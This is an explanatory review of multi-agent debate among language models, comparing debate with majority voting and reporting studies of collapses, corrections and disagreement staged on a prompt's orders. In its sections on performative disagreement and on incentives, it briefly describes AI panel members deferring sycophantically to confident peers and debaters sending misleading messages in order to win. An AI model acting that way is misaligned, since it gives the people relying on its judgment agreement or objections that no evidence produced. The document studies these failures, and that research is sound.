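# Debate and critic panels for AI decisions, and how to tell genuine from performative disagreement

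## How a panel of AI models reaches a decision

Multi-agent debate is a family of procedures in which several AI language models answer the same question, criticise one another's answers and settle on a decision. A language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. ChatGPT and Claude are products built on such models. Debate is intended to help models catch one another's mistakes. A group of models that answer the same question is called a panel, whether or not they see one another's answers. A panel can consist of copies of one model or combine models from different companies.

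An invented example shows how the main arrangements differ. A company has finished a new version of its payment app. The version passes its automated tests, but it makes an irreversible change to the structure of the customer database. The company asks a panel of AI models whether to release the version tonight or hold it back. Each member receives the test results, the release notes and a description of the database change.

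### Prompts, copies and sampling temperature

A model's prompt is the text it receives, which here contains the documents, the question and an instruction such as "answer approve or hold, and give your reasons". A copy of a model is the same model run again, with its own prompt and record of the conversation. Three copies have the same training, so anything it left out is missing from all three. They can still give different answers to the same prompt, because a model's output is partly random.

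*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how copies of the same model can reach different decisions. At each step, the model computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in a fixed vocabulary. The program turns these scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random from them. Each token drawn affects the choice of later ones, so a small early difference can grow. For example, one copy might open its assessment with the test results and arrive at "approve", while another opens with the database and arrives at "hold".

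Sampling temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness enters the draw. *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula. If token k has the score l_k and the temperature is τ, then

Pr(k) = exp(l_k / τ) / Σ_i exp(l_i / τ)

Suppose a model is choosing between two words, "approve" with a score of 2 and "hold" with a score of 1. It picks "approve" 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 73% at 1 and 62% at 2. Three copies of the model, each answering with one word, would split in about three cases out of ten at 0.5 and about seven out of ten at 2, even though all three have read the same documents and compute the same scores. Raising the temperature makes "hold" come up more often, but never makes it the more likely word.

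Copies of a model can also differ for reasons other than temperature. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a provider's servers process requests in batches, and that the make-up of a batch and the details of the arithmetic can slightly shift the probabilities before any draw. Two copies may also unintentionally receive different material, such as when a search tool returns different pages the second time.

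### The same release under three arrangements

The simplest arrangement is a blind round, in which each member answers without seeing the others' answers, followed by a majority vote. Suppose two members answer "approve" and cite the tests, while the third answers "hold" because nobody can reverse the database change. The company releases the app. This method takes little compute, and one member's mistake can't affect another's answer. But the vote ignores the members' reasons, so the warning about the database, which only one member noticed, has no effect on the outcome. Some products use a blind round without a vote. Microsoft's Researcher assistant, for example, has a Model Council mode that runs one question through GPT and Claude at the same time and gives the user both full reports with a summary.

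Peer debate adds more rounds after the blind round. In each, every member receives the question, its own previous response and the other members' responses, and answers again. Yilun Du and colleagues described an early version in 2023, and later experiments use much the same method. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) use this protocol with three copies of one model. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) run three such rounds and then take the majority answer.

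The panel could now hold or approve the release. The two approving members may read the objection about the database, find nothing in the documents to answer it and switch to "hold". The exchange would then have changed the decision because of an objection that the vote had discarded. Or the dissenting member may read two confident approvals and switch to "approve", which would make the panel unanimous even though the database is as dangerous as before.

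A panel member may change its answer during a debate simply because it is asked the question again. To separate this effect from the influence of peers, Batra and colleagues run a no-peer control, in which the same members reconsider the same questions for the same number of rounds, but with the other members' responses removed from the prompt. They count only the difference between the debate and this control as peer influence.

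In the remaining arrangement, the members do different jobs. A planner proposes a decision, here to release the app to all customers tonight. A critic looks for faults and raises the objection about the database. The planner defends or amends the proposal, and an adjudicator makes the final decision. Prompts alone can create such roles. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), three agents running on the same model, GPT-5.5 Chat, judge whether a body of evidence supports a claim. The "skeptic" is prompted to look for contradictions and unsupported parts, the "advocate" to accept paraphrase and direct inference as support, and the "domain expert" to check that the evidence covers the relevant names, quantities and relations. The agents answer alone, then read one another's arguments and may revise their answers.

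The adjudicator in that system is a fixed list of rules rather than a model. A majority of two takes effect before the skeptic's veto, so the skeptic cannot block a claim that the other two accept. Anyone assessing a critic panel has to check what the critic can block, not just what its role is called. A critic may also have no opponent. Microsoft says that in Researcher's Critique feature, GPT writes a report and Claude goes over the draft before delivery.

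An exchange is dialectical when it moves from a proposal through an objection to a synthesis. For the app, the proposal is to release tonight, and the objection is that nobody can reverse the database change. A synthesis might be to rewrite the change so that engineers can undo it, and then release the app to 5% of customers. No member gave that answer in the blind round, and a vote between "approve" and "hold" could not have produced it. A synthesis has to answer the objection. Releasing the unaltered app to half the customers would only be a compromise, because the database change would still be irreversible.

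*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), a proposed format for recording how AI systems reason, sets four conditions that an exchange must meet before its result deserves any weight. The proponent and critic must work in separate contexts. The critic must be judged by the faults it finds, not by whether it agrees. The parties must start from different assumptions, and something outside the dispute, such as a judge, a record of evidence or a formal checker, must settle the verdict. Chang and Chang argue for these conditions but do not test them in an experiment of their own. Still, the conditions expose a weakness in panels made of three copies of one model with three role prompts. The copies have separate contexts, but it is doubtful how far a prompt can give them different starting assumptions.

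### Better answers, or a better-informed judge

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes two purposes of debate. The first is to generate answers, and the panel's members exchange and revise responses to improve their joint output. The second is oversight, an idea that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, in which a judge uses competing arguments to assess an answer that the judge could not have produced or checked alone. For example, the release manager at the payment company may not be able to read the database code, but may be able to follow two models arguing over whether line 40 deletes old records.

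A panel that generates answers succeeds if it beats a single model, or a plain vote that uses as much computation. A debate for oversight succeeds if the judge is right more often with it than without it, even if the debaters never agree. An advocate in such a debate may be doing its job when it defends its assigned side to the end, but extra rounds are pointless in a panel that is meant to revise its answers if its members never change them.

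### Performative disagreement and staged agreement

Performative disagreement can mislead readers of a deliberation. It occurs when a panel member objects because its role or prompt calls for an objection, without assessing the decision differently or responding to evidence. Suppose the engineers have now made the database change reversible. The planner reports, "The attached log shows that we reversed the change in four minutes." The critic replies, "Even so, the risks of this release remain too great." If the critic would have given the same reply without the log, readers learn nothing from it about the log or the release.

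Some prompts guarantee that a critic will object. *RedDebate* (2025), a system in which models debate to make their responses safer, includes a "devil" agent whose instructions include "Do not concede to their viewpoints at any stage". An objection's value as a warning depends on how much more often the critic objects to bad releases than to sound ones. If a critic objects to 90% of bad releases and 10% of sound ones, its objection multiplies the odds that a release is bad by nine. If it objects to every release, its objection leaves the odds unchanged. Counting such an objection as a vote against the release is a mistake, but its content may still be useful, because a critic told to object can find a real fault that an engineer can then verify.

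Qian measured how much disagreement an instruction can create. The experiment took recorded debates between two different models on opinion questions, stopped them at chosen turns and privately told one member to oppose the central conclusion of the previous message. Every reply under this instruction was labeled as disagreement, whereas 52.3% of the replies at the same points in the original debates had reported strong agreement. The members who received these objections also disagreed more often, with 76.0% of their replies reporting qualified disagreement, compared with 25.7% originally. Yet they changed their chosen option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without a forced objection. The questions have no correct answer, so keeping an option is not an error. The results do show that an instruction can produce strong disagreement in a transcript while barely changing the members'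 positions.

Agreement can also mislead when it is staged, meaning that the reasons the members exchanged did not produce it. For example, the dissenting member answers in the blind round, "Hold, because nobody can reverse the database change." After reading the other answers, it says, "My colleagues make a strong case, so I now approve," even though neither colleague has mentioned the database. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) name sycophancy, imitation and the dominance of one member as ways that a panel can reach this kind of consensus. They argue that evaluators should judge the process of a debate as well as its outcome.

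Doing so requires audit metrics, which an evaluator computes from the record of the deliberation. Chang and Chang propose measuring what share of the total movement in the panel's stated probability occurred in turns that also brought new, checked evidence. In the example, if the probability that the release is safe climbs from 0.5 to 0.6 when the reversal log arrives, and then from 0.6 to 0.9 over rounds that add no evidence, the share is 0.1 out of 0.4, or a quarter. The metric is limited because a member may copy its neighbour in a turn when evidence happens to arrive, and that movement still counts toward the share.

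Final accuracy, the usual measure, doesn't show either problem. Batra and colleagues observe that a member that adopts a correct answer from a peer and a member that defers to a confident peer earn the same score. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the total. Li and colleagues give the example of a panel of three copies of the model GLM-4.6 on 200 multiple-choice questions, where the majority was right on 76.0% before the debate and 75.5% after it. The debate had changed six right answers to wrong ones, which Li and colleagues call collapses, and five wrong answers to right ones, which they call corrections. For a decision like the release, accuracy can't even be measured at the time, because nobody has an answer key.

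An objection or agreement is genuine here if it depends on reasons or evidence and would have been different without them. Researchers can test this by changing what a panel member reads. Batra and colleagues reduce the peers' messages to bare answers, or keep the reasoning and delete the answers, and Qian replaces a peer's argument with neutral filler of about the same length. These tests can be run without knowing what a model believes. Qian separately measures the agreement a member reports, the agreement its text expresses and the answer it gives, and holds that none of them alone establishes an underlying belief. A model's written reasons also may not describe the computation that produced its answer.

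Three questions matter to a company considering letting such a panel approve its releases. Does the exchange lead to better decisions than a single model or a plain vote? Are the members' objections independent, or do the members overlook the same faults? How can anyone tell from the record whether the reasons in it affected the result?

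## Debate compared with a simple vote

In most experiments, a debating panel also votes at the end, so a gain over a single model can come from the exchange of arguments or from counting several answers. To separate the two effects, researchers can take a vote on the blind round and measure how much the debate improves on it.

### Early results in favor of debate

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of peer debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, using copies of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each copy first answered without seeing the others' responses. The researchers then prompted each copy to update its answer, using the others' full responses "as additional advice". Most of the experiments used three copies and two rounds, and the copies almost always ended on the same answer.

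The six tasks were doing arithmetic with six numbers, solving school math problems, choosing a strong chess move, writing short biographies of computer scientists, answering exam questions from many subjects (the MMLU set), and naming a legal chess move. The scores below for choosing a strong chess move are a chess program's evaluation of the chosen moves, and the other figures are percentages.

| Task | One copy | One copy reviewing its own answer | Majority vote | Debate |
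|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| School math | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Strong chess moves | 91.4 | 102.1 | 102.2 | 122.9 |
| Biographies | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |
| MMLU exam questions | 63.9 | 57.7 | – | 71.1 |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3 | 38.8 | – | 45.2 |

In Du and colleagues' experiments, debate came first on every task, but only three of the six comparisons include a vote. They left it out of the others because they considered the individual responses hard to compare. Biographies are hard to compare, but MMLU is multiple choice, so a program could have counted the answers. On school math, debate beat the vote by four questions out of 100, within the margin of error. Its lead on arithmetic is much larger. Du and colleagues also reported that some debates ended with every copy of the model confidently affirming the same wrong answer.

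A model can also review its own answer without peers, but Liang, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* that this often fails. They claim that once a model is confident in an answer, reflecting on it produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. They call this "Degeneration-of-Thought". One of their examples asks how many times a circle turns when it rolls once around another circle three times as wide. The obvious answer is three, but the trip around the larger circle adds a fourth turn. GPT-3.5 reviewed its answer of three and said it was confident. In a debate, a second copy disagreed and arrived at four.

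One debate system has two debaters and a judge, which can end the debate once it accepts a solution. The second debater's prompt includes the sentence "You disagree with the affirmative side's points." On 200 arithmetic questions with a tempting wrong answer, GPT-3.5 was right 26.0% of the time alone, 27.5% after reviewing its own answers, 29.5% with a vote over repeated samples, and 37.0% with the debate.

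The evidence that a lone model gets stuck is weaker than these scores suggest. Liang and colleagues ran debates and self-reviews for five rounds and marked by hand whether each turn disagreed with the one before. Turns in the self-reviews rarely disagreed, but the debaters' prompts demanded disagreement, so the comparison partly measures the effect of the prompt. They also report a sampling temperature of 0 for their experiments. If they used that setting for the vote too, its samples would have been nearly identical, making it a weak baseline.

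Later models do change their answers when they reconsider alone. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), copies of GPT-4o reviewed their answers alone on questions where a panel had disagreed, and changed 37% of those answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%, so getting stuck on an answer seems to depend on the model and prompt rather than being a general problem with self-review.

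### Debate against repeated sampling

Self-consistency means sampling one model several times and taking the most common answer, which amounts to a blind round and a majority vote among copies. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (*Should we be going MAD?*, 2023) compared this method with three debate systems, including those of Du and Liang, on seven question sets. They ran the main comparison on GPT-3.5 and tried several settings for each system, such as different prompts and numbers of rounds.

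No method scored highest on every test, even with each system at its best settings. On medical questions from MMLU, the vote scored 78% and Du's debate 73%. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Du's debate scored 64% and the vote 60%. Smit and colleagues also used 50 of Liang's arithmetic questions with tempting wrong answers, where debate should have had its clearest advantage. The vote and Du's debate both scored 56%, and Liang's own system scored 52%. The best method overall was Medprompt, which adds worked examples to the prompt and combines the answers from several runs, without debate.

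Reporting only the best result from many settings overstates the performance of a system that is sensitive to them. Smit and colleagues therefore also chose each system's settings on some question sets and tested them on another set of the same kind. The vote and Medprompt did best on the medical sets. On the other sets, a single model beat every system except the vote and Liang's debate.

Smit and colleagues changed the ranking of the methods with one sentence in the prompt. They told the debaters, "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time", and varied X. High agreement improved Liang's system by about 15% on 376 licensing questions, and 90% agreement moved it from the worst method to the best on the full set of licensing questions. However, the 376 questions came from that full set, so they had tuned the system partly on its own test. On the arithmetic questions with tempting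 wrong answers, more disagreement helped instead. This makes sense if the value of a contrary critic depends on how often the first answer is wrong, but a company rarely knows that before it sets up the panel.

A later benchmark, *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), shows a similar split between kinds of debate. Du's procedure beat a single model on most of the benchmark's question sets, while systems that set the debaters against each other often did worse than a single model. A simple vote usually beats a single model too, so Du's result doesn't show that the debate itself caused the improvement.

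In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured the effects of voting and debate separately by comparing a majority vote on the first answers of five copies of a model with a majority vote after two, three and five rounds of debate. The table gives average accuracy in percent over seven benchmarks for two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, in debates where every member reads every other member's answers.

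| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Five copies, vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Five copies, two rounds of debate | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Five copies, three rounds of debate | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Five copies, five rounds of debate | 70.5 | 67.6 |

The simple vote had the highest average for both models, and scores fell with more rounds of debate. One benchmark distorts Qwen's average, though. On 100 arithmetic problems, the vote scored 99% and the panel scored 67% after five rounds. Without arithmetic, Qwen averages 73.2% with the vote and 73.4% with two rounds of debate, while Llama's vote still leads by about two and a half points. Debate did better on some benchmarks, including commonsense questions, where Qwen scored 85.7% with debate and 83.0% with the vote. Overall, debate seems to have roughly matched the vote at best, and it required more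 calls to the model. With five copies, a vote takes five calls, and two further rounds of debate bring the total to 15. Three copies of GPT-4 gave nearly equal results for both methods on four benchmarks.

Choi and colleagues also found a possible flaw in the earlier evidence. A program must find the final answer in each response before grading or counting it, and it can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. When they used Du's method to extract Qwen's answers to school math problems, debate beat the vote by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told each copy of Qwen to put its final answer in a fixed format, the vote beat debate by 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of the gain that researchers credited to debate may therefore have come from answers that were easier for a program to read.

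### Why the expected belief doesn't move

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for these results. In their model, each member has a positive weight for every possible answer, written α_1 to α_K, where answer 1 is the right one. The weights define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities. To answer, the member draws one set of probabilities from it and then draws an answer using those probabilities. Taking both draws together, the chance that it gives answer k is

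Pr(k) = α_k / (α_1 + … + α_K)

A member with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one answers correctly 60% of the time. In the model, this 60% is the member's belief in the right answer.

In a debate round, the member reads the latest answers it can see, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. Suppose five copies all start with a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on the wrong one, which is a 60% belief in the correct answer. On average, three of them answer correctly, which changes the weights to 6 and 4 and leaves the belief at 60%. If four are right, the weights become 7 and 3 and the belief rises to 70%. If only two are right, the weights become 5 and 5 and the belief falls to 50%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the belief stays at exactly 60%.

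The same calculation works for any starting weights. Let p be the member's belief in the right answer, S its total weight and n the number of answers it reads. It already has a weight of pS on the right answer, and it expects to read np right answers. So

E[new p] = (pS + np) / (S + n) = p

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Given everything that has happened so far, its expected next value equals its current value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, where the gambler may win or lose a great deal but the expected gain is zero. Similarly, belief can rise or fall a long way in a single debate, but according to the theorem, these movements do not tend toward the right answer.

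A majority vote can be right more often than its individual members. If five members are each right 60% of the time, independently, their majority is right 68% of the time, and with 101 members this rises to about 98%. Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough vote almost always picks the right answer if members are more likely to give it than any other single answer, even when its probability is below one half. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, adding members makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

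A simplified example shows how debate can lose this advantage. Five members are split 3 to 2 in favor of the right answer, so an immediate vote would be right. Suppose they debate instead, and in each round every member copies the answer of a randomly drawn member, possibly itself. Because the draws are random, the expected share of right answers stays at 60%, but after one round the wrong answer already has a 32% chance of holding the majority. If the copying continues until all five agree, the panel ends up unanimously right 60% of the time and unanimously wrong 40% of the time.

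The example favors the vote because it starts with a right majority. If the panel starts with two members right and three wrong, an immediate vote is wrong, while copying still reaches the right answer 40% of the time. But suppose again that each member's first answer has an independent 60% chance of being right. Over all possible starts, the vote is right 68% of the time, and copying until everyone agrees is right 60% of the time, the same as asking one member.

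### When the theorem applies, and how to escape it

The theorem requires each member to draw its answer at random from its beliefs. If each of the five copies with weights of 3 and 2 gave its favored answer instead, all of them would be right. The theorem also requires each member's belief to equal the average belief of the members whose answers it reads. This is true of identical copies that all read one another, and of a member that reads only its own answers.

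The martingale result, that debate doesn't change a member's expected belief, applies to a common design. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of 141 studies, finds that in most designs every member reads every other member's full response and the panel then votes. It also finds that researchers adopted this design by convention rather than after comparing it with others. The result may not hold if members are arranged in a line or a ring and read only their neighbors' responses, because their beliefs drift apart. In a panel of different models, one member's expected belief can move toward the others', but the panel's pooled belief is still a martingale if everyone reads everyone and all members have the same total weight.

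Choi and colleagues checked the prediction by tracking the average accuracy of individual members over five rounds, and they describe the results as essentially flat. This fits Qwen on professional medicine, where accuracy stayed at 80%, but on formal logic it fell in every round, from 49% to 40%. The series for arithmetic begins at 54%, although single copies of Qwen averaged 81%. If the series begins after the first exchange, that exchange caused most of the drop in accuracy, which a neutral process doesn't explain. The theorem is a useful baseline, but real debates can do worse than it predicts.

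A protocol can avoid the theorem's limit only if it makes right answers more influential than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues first did this by using the answer key to lock each member's answer once it was right, so that peers could no longer change it. After five rounds, Qwen averaged 82.9% across the benchmarks, compared with 76.9% for the plain vote. Nobody can use this rule on a real decision, because there is no answer key, but it shows how much a panel could gain if it kept its right answers.

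Two practical versions use the previous round's majority in place of the answer key. In one, a member keeps its answer if it matches that majority. In the other, each member has a 30% chance of adopting the majority answer and otherwise gives a new answer. With two rounds of debate, both versions raised Qwen's average from about 73% to 76%, still slightly below the vote without debate, so these rules mostly stop the discussion from undoing the first vote.

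Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, change the debaters' incentives instead. They argue that debaters who compete to win send misleading messages, while those who seek consensus drop informative disagreements too early. They ask debaters to cooperate by sending truthful and informative messages. This method beat earlier debate procedures at tasks such as finding errors. If it works as intended, it breaks the theorem's assumption that a right answer has no more influence than a wrong one.

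### Arguments that members can check

The theorem leaves out arguments that carry checkable information. In the model, a message adds 1 to the weight of an answer whatever reasons come with it. For the payment app, "hold, because nobody can reverse the database change" would count the same as a bare "hold". But a member that reads the first message can check the claim against the database description. If checking makes members give more weight to right answers, their expected belief in the right answer rises. If right answers count double in the earlier example, three right answers and two wrong ones change the weights from 3 and 2 to 9 and 4, and belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 69%.

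Du and colleagues give an example where a peer's reasoning seems to have helped. A 200 GB file downloads at 2 GB a minute. After 40% has downloaded, the computer restarts for 20 minutes, and the download begins again from zero. ChatGPT answered 120 minutes because it counted only the remaining part of the file after the restart. Bard, Google's model at the time, answered 100 minutes, but its working included the correct statement that the whole file takes 100 minutes. In the next round, ChatGPT used that figure and added 40, 20 and 100 to get the correct answer of 160 minutes. Two members that only copied each other's final answers could not have reached 160. But ChatGPT might have found the mistake on a second attempt anyway, so this one example can't establish that Bard's reasoning made the difference.

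Wu, Li and Li (2025) tested debate on logic puzzles in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, where panel members can check every argument. Each character in a puzzle is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The panel must work out each character's role from what the characters say. In a four-character puzzle, for example, Rachel might say that she and Violet have the same role. If a panel member claims that Rachel is a knight and Violet is a knave, the others can see that this is wrong, because Rachel's statement would be false and knights never lie.

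The main panel combined three models of different strengths: GPT-5-nano, Qwen-turbo and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite. Each model first proposed a role for every character. The models then discussed the characters one at a time, and after each discussion, each could revise its answer for that character. Finally, the panel decided each role by majority vote, and a stronger model broke any ties.

Before debate, the panel's vote completely solved 17% of four-character puzzles, and after it, 69%. For eight-character puzzles, the figure rose from 3% to 36%. The average member also improved, from 35% to 77% on the four-character puzzles. If members had simply copied each other's answers without regard to whether they were right, that average would have stayed at 35%, so members either adopted right answers more readily than wrong ones or worked out right answers during the discussion.

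The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the arguments. Going through the characters one by one may itself help a model solve the puzzle, but Wu and colleagues don't report how members did when they worked that way without peers. They also don't compare the debate with a vote that used as many calls. The first vote was also a weak baseline. It did worse than the average member, presumably because two weaker models could outvote the strongest one. Some of the gain may have come from the weaker models adopting the strongest model's answers, and a company could get that benefit by asking the strongest model alone.

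Stronger models recovered more often when they began in a wrong majority. Gemini-2.5-flash ended up right in 34% of these cases and GPT-5-mini in 30%, but Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the weakest, did so in only 4%. Wu and colleagues also had another model, DeepSeek-R1, grade the arguments. Members that followed well-graded arguments ended up right more than 90% of the time, while the rate for members that didn't was usually below 55%. This fits the idea that good arguments help, but DeepSeek-R1 may have given better grades to arguments for answers it recognized as right. Going through all the characters a second time brought no significant gain.

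Hao and colleagues compared debate with reconsidering alone, using exam questions rather than logic puzzles. Five copies of GPT-4o first answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions without seeing each other's answers. They then reconsidered the questions on which they disagreed, either alone, as a control, or after reading their peers' answers and reasons. The majority was right on 76.22% of all questions in the first round, 77.35% after the copies reconsidered alone, and 77.35% after one round of debate, which used 57% more tokens.

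On the questions where the panel had disagreed, individual members were right 42.2% of the time after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading their peers' reasoning. The panel's majority decisions didn't become more accurate, because reading the reasoning turned 107 wrong majorities right and 107 right majorities wrong, compared with reconsidering alone.

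## Answers repaired and answers spoiled in 6,925 debates

Li and colleagues also count changes in both directions. They sort every debate by whether the panel's majority was right in the blind round and whether it was right at the end. For the GLM-4.6 panel whose accuracy slipped from 76.0% to 75.5%, the full table is:

| | Right after debate | Wrong after debate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before debate | 146 | 6 (collapses) | 152 |
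| Wrong before debate | 5 (corrections) | 43 | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

The debate repaired 10.4% of the wrong majorities and spoiled only 3.9% of the right ones. It still lost accuracy because the panel began with three times as many right majorities as wrong ones. If p is the share of majorities that start right, c the share of wrong ones that debate corrects and k the share of right ones that collapse, then

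change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pk

At GLM-4.6's rates, debate helps only if p is below about 73%, and here p was 76%. The rates probably change with question difficulty, so this threshold doesn't apply to other tasks.

The formula also helps interpret an earlier result. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) counted changes in individual members' answers and found more from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A panel that starts mostly right has more right answers that can change to wrong, so this result doesn't prove that members find wrong answers more convincing.

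### Debate against the first vote

Li and colleagues' main study uses MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. Each panel had three copies of one model, at sampling temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, which debated for three rounds after the blind round. The prompt told each copy that it could change its answer if it found a genuine error in its own reasoning, and should otherwise defend it. The wider study covers 14 models, but the 6,925 debates come from six of them. These debates produced 253 collapses, all but two of them in four small open models:

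| Model | Debates | Majority right before debate | Collapses | Corrections | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,003 | 50.7% | 86 | 98 | +0.6 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 2,161 | 50.6% | 112 | 174 | +2.9 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,161 | 45.3% | 50 | 461 | +19.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 | 28.0% | 3 | 71 | +34.0 points |
| All four | 6,525 | 48.2% | 251 | 804 | +8.5 points |

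For all four models, the answer after debate was right more often than the initial majority. Debate turned 8% of the right majorities wrong and 24% of the wrong ones right. Right majorities were also stable in Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles, where members that started in a right majority ended up right more than 97% of the time.

The size of the gain depends heavily on Qwen3-4B, which supplied 461 of the 804 corrections. Without it, the gain falls from 8.5 points to 3.3. Qwen3-8B's gain also looks unusual. Its first majority answers were right on only 28% of the questions, although its single answers were right about 60% of the time on 188 MMLU-Pro questions elsewhere in the study. Its debates may have started from unusually poor answers that were easy to improve. Li and colleagues also chose each model's question pool by how readily the model changed its answers in a separate test, so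 both collapses and corrections may be more common here than on ordinary questions.

These results seem to conflict with those of Choi and colleagues, whose small models did best when they voted without debating. Part of the difference may be that Li and colleagues used a weaker vote. Their panels had three members, compared with five in Choi's, and three copies often give three different answers. When that happens, Li and colleagues take the answer whose letter comes first in the alphabet. This rule settled about 10% of the votes in the debates they checked. If the copies later agree on the right answer, debate gets credit for a correction, even though the panel never had a real majority to correct. Debate also used 12 answers per question, while the first vote used three, and Li and colleagues don't test a vote among 12 copies. The study therefore shows that debate beat a weak vote among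 three copies, but a larger vote might do as well as debate or better.

The theory allows for both outcomes. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) includes both the martingale argument and a proof that debate can beat the initial majority. The proof requires, among other conditions, that at least one member's first response aligns strongly with the truth. A member who correctly disagrees with the majority could meet that condition.

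### How much of the gain comes from peers

In a follow-up, Li and colleagues compared debate with a no-peer control they call private revision, starting both from the same saved answers. Across 12 combinations of model and question set, with 2,000 questions each, private revision scored 1.4 to 4.8 points lower than debate.

Most of that difference came from ties. The follow-up dropped the alphabetical rule and counted every tie as wrong. Copies that revised alone changed fewer right majorities into wrong ones, but they more often ended with three different answers. Li and colleagues then scored ties by the chance that a random pick would be right, so a three-way tie containing the right answer earned a third of a point. With this scoring, private revision scored between 1.6 points below debate and 0.4 points above it. Reading peers' answers mainly helped the copies settle on one answer, and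 added at most a point or two of accuracy beyond that.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found no benefit from peers. They ran panels of ten copies of three small models on difficult math and science questions. Copies that revised alone were at least as accurate as copies that debated, and debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Ties for first place are probably rarer among ten copies than among three, which would remove debate's main advantage in Li's follow-up. Bertalanič and Fortuna also cut each peer's reasoning to about 140 tokens, so members may not have seen enough of an argument to check it.

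Li and colleagues ran 11 tests of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and all 11 produced collapses as well as corrections. The table gives the seven tests on MMLU-Pro. A collapse here includes a right majority that ends in a tie, and the last column compares the number of right answers after private revision with the number after debate.

| Model | Collapses | Corrections | Accuracy before and after debate | Private revision against debate |
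|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18 of 656 | 16 of 317 | 65.60%, 66.20% | −6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15 of 716 | 17 of 264 | 71.60%, 72.50% | −8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24 of 737 | 17 of 241 | 73.70%, 73.80% | −13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 of 754 | 7 of 212 | 75.40%, 76.30% | −13 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 87 of 472 | 42 of 344 | 47.20%, 47.20% | −44 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 43 of 1,384 | 78 of 488 | 69.20%, 73.25% | −26 |
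| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 33 of 1,491 | 49 of 402 | 74.55%, 76.95% | −22 |

R1-Distill-Llama-8B had the same accuracy before and after debate on 1,000 questions. Debate spoiled 87 right majorities and repaired 42 wrong ones, and this net loss of 45 was offset by 45 right answers from panels that began without a majority. The table of four outcomes leaves out such panels, so it needs a third row wherever ties are common.

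For gpt-oss-20b at low effort, debate added 81 right answers over 2,000 questions. Corrections outnumbered collapses by 35, and panels that began in a tie account for the other 46. Private revision ended with 26 fewer right answers than debate, so about two-thirds of the improvement didn't require peers. More reasoning effort made the first vote more accurate and reduced both collapses and corrections. Li and colleagues didn't test whether one copy with a much longer reasoning budget would do better still.

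### Replaying the debates with a stopping rule

A company that worries about collapses could stop some debates and keep the first vote. Li and colleagues evaluate such rules by signed replay, which needs no new debates. They go through the saved records, and wherever a rule would have stopped the debate, they replace the final majority with the initial one. This prevents any collapse in those debates but also loses any correction. The value of a rule g is

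U(g) = w_coll × (collapses prevented) − w_corr × (corrections lost)

where the two weights express how much each kind of change matters. With both weights at 1, dividing U by the number of debates gives the change in accuracy.

Stopping every debate prevents all 251 collapses in the four open models but loses all 804 corrections, so U is −553 and accuracy falls by 8.5 points. A company that ranked rules only by the collapses they prevent would give this one a perfect score. The rule breaks even only if a collapse counts 3.2 times as much as a correction, which is hard to justify. For the payment app, a bad release does the same damage whether the panel's answer changed from "hold" to "approve" or was "approve" from the start. A bad release and a needless delay do different amounts of harm, but a collapse or a lost correction can cause either one.

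Li and colleagues also tried a more selective rule to keep the corrections. It restored the first majority only if it changed in the first debate round, where 149 of the 253 collapses began. On a separate set of 1,255 debates, the rule prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections, a net gain of 18. But every collapse in that set came from four Qwen models whose responses mostly stopped before giving a final answer, apparently because they had reached a length limit. The program then had to guess the answer from the text. When Li and colleagues reran these models with long reasoning switched off, Qwen3.5-9B's collapse rate fell from 47.6% to 2.5%. After the reruns, the rule prevented 16 collapses and lost 17 corrections.

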